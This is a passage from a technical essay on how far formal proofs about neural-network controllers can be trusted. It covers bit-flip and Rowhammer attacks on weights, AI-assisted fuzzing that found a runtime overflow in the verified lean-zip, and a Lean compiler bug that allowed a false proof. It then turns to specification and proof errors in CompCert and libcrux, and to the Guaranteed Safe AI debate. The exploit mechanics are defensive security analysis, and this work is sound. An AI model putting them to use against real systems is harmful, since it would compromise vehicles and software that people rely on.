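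A single flipped bit can send the crosswind car off the road. In 32-bit floating point, the weight −2 is stored as a sign bit of 1, the exponent 10000000 and 23 zeros. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes the weight to 0, the same change that sent the car off the road at the third step.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verification research usually considers changes to a network's inputs, not to its weights. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied changes to the weights in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. They used networks with 8-bit weights for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They selected 55 cases in which they had already proved that a network satisfied a safety property, then checked whether the property would still hold if an attacker flipped up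 to one, two or four bits in any single parameter.

| Result | Number of the 165 cases |
|---|---|
| The property survives every such change | 14 |
| Some change breaks the property | 133 |
| No answer within an hour | 18 |

A valid proof about a network therefore gives little assurance about the same network with one damaged weight. But for each property, the method's faster stage found that damage to at least 98 percent of the parameters, on average, was harmless. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip is thus far more dangerous than random errors. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which 11 to 17 chosen flips ruined an image classifier, while hundreds of random ones did little.

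Attackers used to need a network's weights to choose which bit to flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that does not need them. Rowhammer also works on graphics processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped single bits in the memory of an NVIDIA card and cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percent, assuming the card's error correction was off. Rowhammer needs DRAM, the memory in larger computers, so it threatens a car's main computer but not the neural PX4 drone, which uses a different type of RAM built into its microcontroller.

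Error-correcting memory is the usual defence. The common kind stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies it to network weights. Three or more flips in the same word can go undetected. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes in its simulations that a third of radiation strikes flip more than one bit. Chip designers can reduce the risk of several flips in one word by placing its bits far apart.

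A monitor for ψ also catches bad commands caused by a flipped weight. The monitor's own constants can flip, but there are so few that a program can store three copies of each and use the value that at least two copies share.

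## Testing verified software at the edges of its proofs

A drone with a proved monitor, an isolating kernel and memory-safe drivers still contains code that no proof covers, and nobody has time to test all of it thoroughly. Researchers have attacked and audited several verified programs in other fields, and the places where they found bugs are a good guide to where a controller needs testing.

### What 106 million tests found in lean-zip

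The zlib library compresses data inside a great many other programs. A version called lean-zip is written in Lean, the theorem prover and programming language that TorchLean also uses. Ten AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems states that, for any array of bytes smaller than 1 GB,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes an attempt to break the program with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The researcher first deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The researcher also removed optional links to the original C library, leaving only Lean code.

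Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to provoke crashes and memory errors. Fuzzing alone detects only the errors that crash the program, so Claude also built versions with sanitizers, which are compiler options that add checks to C code. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops the program when it writes just past a buffer, even if the write would have done no visible damage.

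Sixteen fuzzers ran in parallel for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib. None of this produced a memory error in the C code that Lean had generated from lean-zip. Claude did find two bugs in the code around the verified part. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs. The other was a crash in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, and no theorems had been proved about that parser.

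The proofs probably explain only part of the clean result. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The theorem above also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can give the decompressor any file.

### How a huge length led to a 23-byte buffer

A ZIP file gives the compressed size of each item it contains. The archive parser passed this number, n, straight to Lean's function for reading files, without comparing it with the real size of the file. The runtime then requested memory for a 24-byte header and n bytes of data. On a 64-bit computer, sums wrap around to zero at 2^64, so for the largest possible n the calculation was

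24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then let the C library read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow. Reading stops at the end of the file, so an attacker could control the overflow's length by choosing the file's length.

Only the 24 largest values of n wrap around. If the file gives a size of several exabytes instead, the sum is correct, but no computer has that much memory, so the program stops, which is the crash in the archive parser. The standard unzip program avoids this crash by first checking the size against the file. Both bugs began with an unchecked length, as did the overflow in PX4's radio parser.

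A fuzzer that picked 64-bit lengths at random would almost never hit one of those 24 values. Good fuzzers deliberately try extreme numbers, and a team that writes its own test files should too.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) describes the fix, which Lean's developers released on 14 April. The runtime now checks its arithmetic wherever it calculates how much memory to request, so an oversized read ends in an out-of-memory error. Until then, every Lean 4 program ran on the flawed runtime, however much of the program had been proved.

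### When compiled code and its definition disagree

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a Lean bug that could make a false proof pass. For some functions, Lean keeps both a logical definition for proofs and faster compiled code for running programs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* concerns a function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string.

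A proof can use both versions through the command native_decide. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, normally uses the logical definitions, which can be slow. With native_decide, Lean compiles a yes-or-no statement, runs it and, if the answer is yes, records the statement as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Trail of Bits used the logical definition to prove that the slice was empty and native_decide to prove that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

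The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For this proof, it listed three standard axioms and one that `native_decide` had added, which showed that the proof depended on the compiler.

The bug also affected memory safety. Lean's developers repaired that part within about three hours of the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions five days later. The complete fix is in Lean 4.34.0-rc1, and stable releases up to 4.33.1 have the bug. A team that verifies a neural network in Lean may well want to use native_decide because the calculations are long. Its safety proof would then also depend on Lean's compiler and runtime.

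### Where earlier studies found bugs

Researchers found long ago that proved code can be clean while the code around it is faulty. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. They didn't need to know the right output in advance, and they found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

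CompCert, the verified C compiler, was one of the 11 compilers tested. The six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code were all in its unproved front end, which turns the text of a program into the compiler's internal form. Two more bugs arose because its model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a 16-bit field, but the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the faulty output. Testing also revealed a handful of crashes. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which optimises the program, although every other compiler had bugs there.

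Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) later reviewed CompCert's bug record in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They found two bugs in the front end and most of the rest in the final stage, which writes out the processor's instructions as text. In one case, CompCert printed the arguments of a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. For the crosswind car, swapping the last two arguments could turn −2·1 + 0 = −2 into −2·0 + 1 = 1. The bug went unnoticed because CompCert uses that instruction only when the programmer explicitly requests it. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute such bugs to tedious code and a lack of systematic tests, which ordinary software engineering can fix.

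Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Two were in specifications.
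- Three were in the verification tools.

Researchers searched the verified protocols for bugs for more than eight months and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The shim layers and similar connecting code typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. In one system, the server assumed that a single network read would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived.

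One of the 11 shim-layer bugs is harder to classify because the crash happened in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, and it ran out of stack, the memory reserved for unfinished calls, when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not covered memory use. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime, but a flight controller with 1 MB of RAM would still crash, and probably much sooner.

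### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

The most serious challenge to this pattern comes from cryptography. The company Cryspen develops libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries written in Rust. Parts of libcrux have proofs in F*, including parts of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new standards for key exchange and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, presents thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. (Kobeissi's texts call the company CE Labs.)

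One of the nine concerned hpke-rs, which used a 32-bit message counter to produce a value that must be different for every message. The counter silently wrapped around to zero, after which the values repeated and attackers could forge or read messages, depending on the cipher. Another flaw was in fallback code for Arm processors that lack a certain instruction. According to the GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this code passed on the wrong arguments, which led to incorrect hashes, shared secrets and signatures.

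The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's company, explains three of them. The first can be checked by hand. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits. Decompression multiplies the compressed number x by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor and then dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 and belongs in the compression formula. For d = 4 and x = 1, this gives

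- correct formula: (3329 + 8) / 16 = 208 after dropping the remainder
- specification: (3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312 after dropping the remainder.

The second error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM keeps some polynomials in a transformed form that makes multiplication faster, and the specification added one of these to polynomials in ordinary form. Both errors were in the specification, and the Rust code was correct.

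The third error was in a proof, where a lemma stated that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, fit in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the lemma for 1-bit numbers without changing the limit. *Verification Theatre* reports the fourth error, a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA. This error made proofs about code for Intel's vector instructions unsound, because those proofs took facts about multiplication as axioms.

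The false lemma remained because F* never checked it. By default, the build accepted the proofs of slow modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that changed this setting. The project's status page listed the module's correctness as verified, but a comment in the module gave a weaker status.

### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026, before Symbolic Software published the errors in specifications and proofs. In the reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) accepts that verified libraries have bugs but says they are in the unverified parts, such as wrappers and code for particular processors. Bhargavan takes the blame for the faulty Arm code, which never ran on the newer machines used for testing, and adds that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code at that point.

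The reply also gives figures for HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to develop. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found in nine years were in the unverified C. Twice, however, the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

Bhargavan writes that all the code must be reverified before developers merge any change. Symbolic Software contradicts this, describing a build in which some proofs never run and quoting the settings that cause this. Those settings are stronger evidence than Bhargavan's general description of the process.

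Both sides have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen has customers for its verified libraries. The dispute has also become personal. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes, while GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of Cryspen's advisory, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the flaws. Neither the quarrel nor the commercial interest affects the arithmetic. In March 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that libcrux had passed the company's tests for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

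*Verification Theatre* compares libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and finds the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented what was proved, ran the proofs automatically and told users what the proofs did not cover.

### Wrong specifications and skipped proofs

The table counts the bugs by location. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and groups the stack overflow with the bugs in unproved code, as Fonseca and colleagues do.

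| Verified software | Proved code | Specifications, axioms and proofs | Unproved code and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The counts depend on where people looked. For example, the researcher who attacked lean-zip deleted the specifications first, so could not have found a wrong one.

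A common reading of such results, that bugs lie outside the proof, holds for the four errors in libcrux only if "the proof" means statements that a tool has checked. Every proof about a program includes a specification, but no tool can check whether the specification expresses what people want. Axioms are by definition accepted without checking, and the build had exempted the slow modules from checking.

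Symbolic Software argues that completing all the proofs would only have shown the code correct against a wrong definition. This seems mistaken for libcrux's decompression formula. The Rust code returns 208 where the specification requires 312, so no valid proof could show that they agree, and any attempt would have exposed the error. Fonseca and colleagues point out that proved code can be wrong only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the mistake in the code. In libcrux's decompression, only the specification was wrong. The danger was that somebody might later write code to match it.

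Both mistakes sometimes occur together. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) cites two bugs that Kang and colleagues found in CompCert's verified code, one hidden by an incomplete specification and the other by an invalid axiom. Monniaux and Boulmé write that none of the problems they found were in the verified parts, so the two accounts differ at least in what they count as verified. The distinction hardly matters for a vehicle, because the compiled controller would be wrong either way.

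### AI-assisted bug finding

Looking for memory errors used to take experts weeks or months, which gave obscure code some protection. The attack on lean-zip took one researcher and one AI agent a weekend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reports that a system from the company AISLE found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's developers fixed in their January release, including the overflow in the code for CMS messages. Some of the 12 dated back to 1998, even though OpenSSL is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. A drone's parser is examined much less, so the absence of known bugs in it is weak evidence that it has none.

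AI also finds errors that memory safety doesn't prevent. Rustls is a Rust library that secures network connections. According to Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes*, OpenAI found thirteen of the bugs fixed in that release, including two of the four security flaws. None of the four is a memory error, by Phoronix's description. One let an unauthenticated peer make the program reserve up to 1 GB of memory, much as a false file size did with lean-zip's parser. Trail of Bits found the disagreement in Lean while testing a new method of code review with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

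Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal meets its specification. The proof covers the compiled program for 64-bit Arm processors rather than the source code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes about 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect that reasoning to the program's instructions. The agents flagged one percent of the code for people to review.

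A proof about the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, so a bug like CompCert's swapped arguments could not go undetected. But it adds to that base a model of the processor and the operating system, which the agents also wrote. If the model gets one instruction wrong, the proof can be wrong in the same way as the proofs that relied on CompCert's PowerPC model.

### Mapping the boundary and re-running the proofs

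Testing a learned controller should start with a list of every component in the final build. For each component, the list should state what has been proved and whether the proof covers the source code or the machine code. It should also cover memory use and running time, which many proofs omit. For lean-zip, such a list would have shown at once that no theorems covered the archive parser.

The engineer then lists what the proved code assumes at each interface with unproved code. VeriPhy makes this easy because its monitor interacts with the outside world through six C functions with a short specification. In a flat build of PX4, the engineer must also list the assumption that no other code writes to the monitor's memory.

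The next step is to run all the proofs again from a clean copy, with every option for skipping them turned off. Even then, the tools may report success when they have failed. Fonseca and colleagues found a case in IronFleet, one of the three distributed systems. Its build tool read the verifier's output only as far as the first message, so it missed a second message about the prover crashing. The crash came from mixing 32-bit and 64-bit files. With both faults present, the tool accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

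Teams can guard against this by testing the tools on a false claim. For the crosswind car, they can replace the weight −2 with 0 and use the solver, Marabou, to check whether the altered network meets ψ. The result should be negative, with readings that violate the condition, such as x0 = 1. Teams should also stop the solver mid-run and confirm that the build fails.

### Listing the axioms

Lean's `#print axioms` shows what a theorem assumes, and other theorem provers have similar commands. In F*, searching for the commands that accept a statement without proof gives a first list of assumptions, but the build settings need checking too, as libcrux shows. The Agda file that Vehicle produces for the crosswind car should assume that the network meets ψ. Any further assumption needs an explanation.

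The standard axioms of logic rarely cause trouble. Axioms about external code, hardware or the result of a computation are riskier, because the actual behavior may differ from what they state. Each of these should have its own test. For example, a program can test an axiom about a processor instruction by running the instruction on many values, including the extremes, and comparing the results with the axiom.

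A typo can also make an axiom contradictory. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an axiom stating that a constant is a natural number below 10. If someone types 0 instead of 10, no such number exists, and every statement becomes provable. They guard against this by separately proving that a suitable number exists. With the correct bound, 0 is enough to prove this, but the proof fails if the bound is mistyped as 0.

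Translating code from one language to another can add assumptions that no list of axioms shows clearly. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, which translates libcrux's Rust code to F*. It presents five small programs that compile, pass their functional tests and translate without a warning, yet contain a security gap. Kobeissi wrote these programs to show what hax can miss, so they are not evidence of flaws in libcrux. A team that uses such a translator should run the original and translated versions on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Csmith is used to test compilers.

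### Fuzzing parsers, drivers and the runtime

Testing should start with the parsers that strangers can reach. On a PX4 drone, these include the code for the pilot's radio and the part of the MAVLink parser that runs before the signature check. Parsers for stored files should come next, then the inference runtime and the drivers. Tests should set each length and count field to 0, to the largest number the field can hold, and to values around every limit, such as 63, 64 and 65 for a 64-byte buffer.

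Sanitizers need far more memory than a small flight controller has, so the team has to compile this code for an ordinary computer. In a 64-bit build, the sum 24 + n wraps around only near 2^64, but on the drone's 32-bit chip it wraps near 2^32, so the team should also test a 32-bit build. Any inputs that cause trouble should then be rerun on the real board.

The code that connects proved and unproved parts needs a different kind of test. Fonseca and colleagues linked small test programs directly to one system's shim layer, without the verified code, and checked the properties that the proof assumed. They also wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating system errors. Their full set of tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

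VeriPhy's sensing function would suit this method. A test can place the function's array between two blocks of known bytes, call the function while the sensor sends late, duplicated or incomplete data, and check that the blocks haven't changed. The test should also confirm that the function fills the whole array with current values, because an old reading left in the array would break the proof's assumptions even without a memory error.

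If 105,823,818 randomly chosen tests find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 35 million, at 95 percent confidence. A component that handles 650 inputs a second gets through 35 million in about 15 hours. Fuzzers don't choose inputs purely at random, which usually helps them find failures, but attackers also choose their inputs deliberately.

Some errors are also so rare that testing will probably miss them. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) describes one in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code. A missing step could, in rare cases, let numbers go outside their expected range and produce a wrong result. Apple found the error through formal verification before release and recommends combining proofs with conventional tests.

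### Testing the specification

One way to test a specification is to add a bug to the program deliberately and check whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer detected repeated requests. If a client sent a request twice, the program could then carry it out twice, but it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not rule this out. Users might reasonably have expected it to, and the developers added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

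For the crosswind car, an engineer could swap the controller's two readings in the model, reverse the sign of its output, or omit the velocity update. Each change can send the car off the road, so each should make the proof of Φ fail. If the proof still succeeds, the model or the safety property is missing something.

The limit of 1.25 in ψ allows a sharper test because it leaves no margin on the road. Raising it to 1.26 should make the second half of the proof fail, while lowering it to 1.24 should not affect that half. Trying both changes checks whether the theorem prover is using the limit at all.

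A condition can also test nothing. In Chapar, another of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, a check in a client program repeated the condition under which the check ran, so it was always true. The same could happen to ψ if a typing error replaced "at most 3.25 in size" with "at most −3.25 in size". No reading meets that condition, so every network would pass. The team can detect the error by using the solver to search for a single pair of readings to which ψ applies.

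Other tests compare the specification with something its author did not write. Running the libcrux specification itself on published test values for ML-KEM would have exposed the wrong decompression formula. For a vehicle, the nearest equivalent is a recorded drive or flight. The engineer feeds the logged wind, readings and commands into the four rules of the model and compares the predicted positions with the measured ones. Someone other than the specification's author should choose the recordings, which should include the roughest weather the vehicle will operate in.

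## Stating the guarantee and deciding whether it is strong enough

Whoever decides whether a drone may fly over people will rarely read its proofs or test logs, and will instead read a statement about them. That statement has to make clear what the proof covers, what it assumes and how well the team has checked each assumption.

### A bad and a good statement for PX4's neural mode

Nobody has proved PX4's neural flight mode safe. For the sake of an example, suppose that somebody had proved that its network keeps the drone within 2 metres of its target position. A bad statement of this result would be:

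> PX4's neural flight mode is provably safe.

The proof only concerns the drone's distance from a target, but a reader could take "safe" to mean that the drone never hits anyone. The sentence leaves out the firmware version, so the reader can't tell whether the radio parser still has the overflow. It also lists no assumptions, so nobody can tell when the guarantee stops applying.

A better statement names the property, the exact software and the conditions. The limits on distance, wind, error and delay are invented.

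> While the neural flight mode is active, the drone stays within 2 metres of its target position if the assumptions below hold. This guarantee applies to the 1.2 kg test quadcopter with one firmware image, a flat build of PX4 1.17.0-rc2 (hash on file). It does not apply to take-off, landing or flight without a position signal.

| Assumption | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone moves as the model predicts in wind up to 6 metres per second | Recorded flights that match the model | Stronger wind, other propellers, a heavier load |
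| Each position reading is off by at most 5 cm and at most 20 milliseconds old | Tests of the motion capture system and the relay computer | Another hall, new relay software |
| Rounding changes each output by less than the proof's margin | A calculated error bound for this runtime and chip | A new compiler, runtime or network |
| Each control cycle finishes before the next measurement | Measured time of 138 out of 1,538 microseconds, but no proved maximum | Any added or newly enabled module |
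| Ordinary writes cannot change the weights | The linker's map file, which places them in flash | Any rebuild |
| The thrust coefficient and flight mode keep their settings | Message signing, with a key that the owner installed over USB | A stolen key, a compromised device that holds the key |
| No other code changes the network's pointers, inputs or outputs | None, and the log code has a known overflow | Any memory error that reaches them |

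The last row has no supporting evidence and one known flaw, so a careful reader would not rely on this guarantee. The statement is still good because it lets the reader see the problem. Moving to a release without the log overflow would remove the known flaw but add no evidence. Moving the network to a larger processor under seL4 would add two pieces of evidence, the kernel's integrity proof for that board and the file that lists each compartment's access to memory.

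The third column also shows which failures people can notice. A pilot can measure the wind, and a technician can compare the firmware's hash with the one on file, but nobody on the ground can see a stray write to a pointer. A rule such as "don't fly in strong wind" therefore doesn't help with the failure in the last row, which needs a proof, isolation or a monitor in place before take-off.

### What a weak assumption costs

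A short formula shows how much a weak assumption matters:

chance of a violation ≤ chance of a violation while all assumptions hold + chance that some assumption fails

The bound is valid because every violation happens either while all the assumptions hold or when at least one has failed. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of each assumption's individual chance of failing, even if the failures are related.

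Suppose, using invented figures, a memory error corrupts something the proof relies on once in 100,000 flight hours, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The proof makes the first term of the formula zero, so the bound is one violation in 100,000 hours. If the target is one in a billion hours, the bound misses it by a factor of 10,000. A better proof about the network can't lower the bound, because the first term is already zero.

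The true rate may be lower than the bound, since many stray writes do no harm. If only one corrupting error in 100 sent the drone out of its permitted area, violations would occur once in 10 million hours, which is still 100 times the target rate. Testing isn't a practical way to show that the drone meets the target. To show with 95 percent confidence that there is at most one violation in a billion hours, a team would need about 3 billion hours without a violation, or roughly 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 drones flying continuously.

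*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar formula for errors in the model of the world. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. PX4's network takes 2,340,000 steps an hour, so even if ε were one in a billion, the formula would allow about one failure every 430 hours. Anyone who quotes a failure rate should therefore say whether it is per step, per hour or per flight.

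### When an attacker chooses the moment

A rate of one error in 100,000 hours applies to the messages, files and timings that a drone meets by chance. An attacker who knows about an overflow can send the message that triggers it on the first flight. For that flight, the chance that the assumption fails is close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Redundancy has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, the probability that both fail is at most 1/n². Two processors that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet the target if their failures were independent. But they are not independent if both processors run the same parser, because one malformed message can stop them both.

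For deliberate attacks, the statement should replace the rate with a description of the attacker, such as "anyone within radio range who does not have the signing key". The evidence then has to cover everything this attacker can reach. Commenting on the wider debate about proofs for AI, Omohundro similarly says that proofs about the software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels the designers intended, but that proofs against physical attacks also need a model of the device.

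### What advocates of guaranteed safety ask of the software

That wider debate concerns AI systems far more capable than a drone's controller, but it raises the same question of how much a proof covers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI deployed only with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They ask more of the surrounding software than anyone else in the debate. The operating system would also be proved code, would refuse to run any program without a proof, and would run on hardware that meets a formal specification. They cite seL4 as an example of what people have achieved with "gargantuan effort", and expect AI to do such work quickly.

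They also expect the deployed program to be ordinary code rather than a neural network. AI would learn a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into code that is easier to verify. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, describes a small example in which a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool extracted a Python program from it, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly. If this worked for a flight controller, the trusted base would no longer include the interpreter and its writable pointers. But binary addition has a known, simple algorithm, and a network that balances a quadcopter in gusts may not contain one that simple.

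They base the need for proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may find it. This is sound for a fully specified program, but it only requires that a proof exist. A correct driver has no flaw for an attacker to find, even if nobody has written the proof. Omohundro later made a more modest claim, that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. PX4's record, with two overflows in the same radio parser, fits that claim well.

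Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of methods, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The verifier can produce a proof or an upper limit on the chance of harm. For the crosswind car, the four rules are the world model, the edges of the road are the safety specification, and the solver and theorem prover together are the verifier.

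They don't discuss what happens if the program that runs the network, or the one that runs the verifier, has a memory error. Their definition does include hardware and software components in the system that needs the guarantee. For a self-driving car, they call for formal models of the car's other components and for monitors that check the model's assumptions during a drive. They also propose using AI to translate C into safer languages such as Rust and to replace old software with verified versions.

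Their scale for verifiers is still useful. It runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Fuzzing is at levels 4 and 5, and they consider only level 8 and above strong enough. By that standard, a team that has fuzzed its parsers thoroughly still lacks a strong enough guarantee about them.

### Whether a guarantee can reach the physical world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas a drone is a physical object. In the main example, the Perseverance rover's engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software,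 so eliminating that risk would still leave the other 80 percent.

Dickson treats software as the part that formal verification handles well, and says little about parsers, drivers or unproved code that shares memory with proved code. That view is too generous for a drone with a flat build. Dickson comes closer to the problem in the essay's fifth objection, which is about how anyone knows that the machine in the proof is the machine in front of them. Dickson concludes that people would have to keep inspecting the hardware, the code and the tools that built it.

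In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that there are gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and that a world model only moves the problem to whether the model is right. He also says that conclusions which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. That may be true for the models the talk is about, which have billions of parameters, but it is too strong for a small controller whose proof leaves a margin for rounding.

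*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that guarantees concern a model but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. Similarly, the crosswind proof allows any change of wind up to 1 instead of predicting the wind. The proof also has no time limit, which counters Dickson's claim that guarantees can cover only short periods. Whether the wind and the sensor stay within their limits has to be measured, and on that point Dickson is right.

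To answer Dickson's question about the machine, the reply proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic authentication that ties a proof to a particular system. Like remote attestation, this would identify the firmware but not detect later memory errors. The reply also says DARPA's HACMS programme showed that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs, but the programme's few weeks of attacks cannot establish that.

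Part of the dispute comes from loose wording. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that machines that make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Both critics took this to require predicting what any DNA sequence would do to a human body, which is far beyond current biology. Omohundro replied that the intended property was much narrower, that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. An engineer could plausibly prove that, but the proof would depend on the list, the machine's software and the parser that reads each order.

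### The highway study, where the models disagreed

A study of a simulated car shows how the world model can fail even when the proof is correct. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car in a single lane never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The core of the proof compares stopping distances. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the controlled car can count on braking at only 4. The front car needs 90 metres to stop and the controlled car needs 112.5, so the gap must exceed 22.5 metres plus any distance the controlled car loses before it next reacts.

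The network outputs three scores, for braking, idling and accelerating, and other software picks the highest and sets the acceleration. Prebet and colleagues wrote a formula stating that this software works correctly and resets a clock. They proved that their condition on the network is sufficient if that formula holds. Few proofs state their assumptions about the surrounding code so precisely, but the formula doesn't show that the code satisfies them.

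The trouble came from the simulator in which the networks learned to drive. The written specification defined "brake" as slowing down. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a second controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore speed up when it "braked", because its new target was 15. The proof applied to the specification, so it did not cover the simulated car.

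The researchers switched to a setting that matched the specification and trained a new network. Their verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network could act unsafely. Simulations from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all of these crashes. The simulated traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had never learned to allow for it. Even from starting positions where the car could have stayed safe, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car. A monitor in the style of VeriPhy reduced the crashes to zero, although the researchers wrote it in Python without VeriPhy's proofs about machine code.

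A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Some of the resulting crashes happened even when the car braked fully, which the theorem rules out. Those crashes were simulator errors. The simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and the crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter. For example, a car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 10 metres, but it stops after 10.5 metres in a simulator that takes ten steps per second and uses the speed at the start of each step.

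Memory safety and isolation would not have caught any of these errors. For the PX4 statement, the first row of the table therefore needs evidence from real flights, because a simulator can be wrong in the same way as the model, or in a different way that hides the model's mistakes.

### Whether AI-written proofs can outpace AI-found flaws

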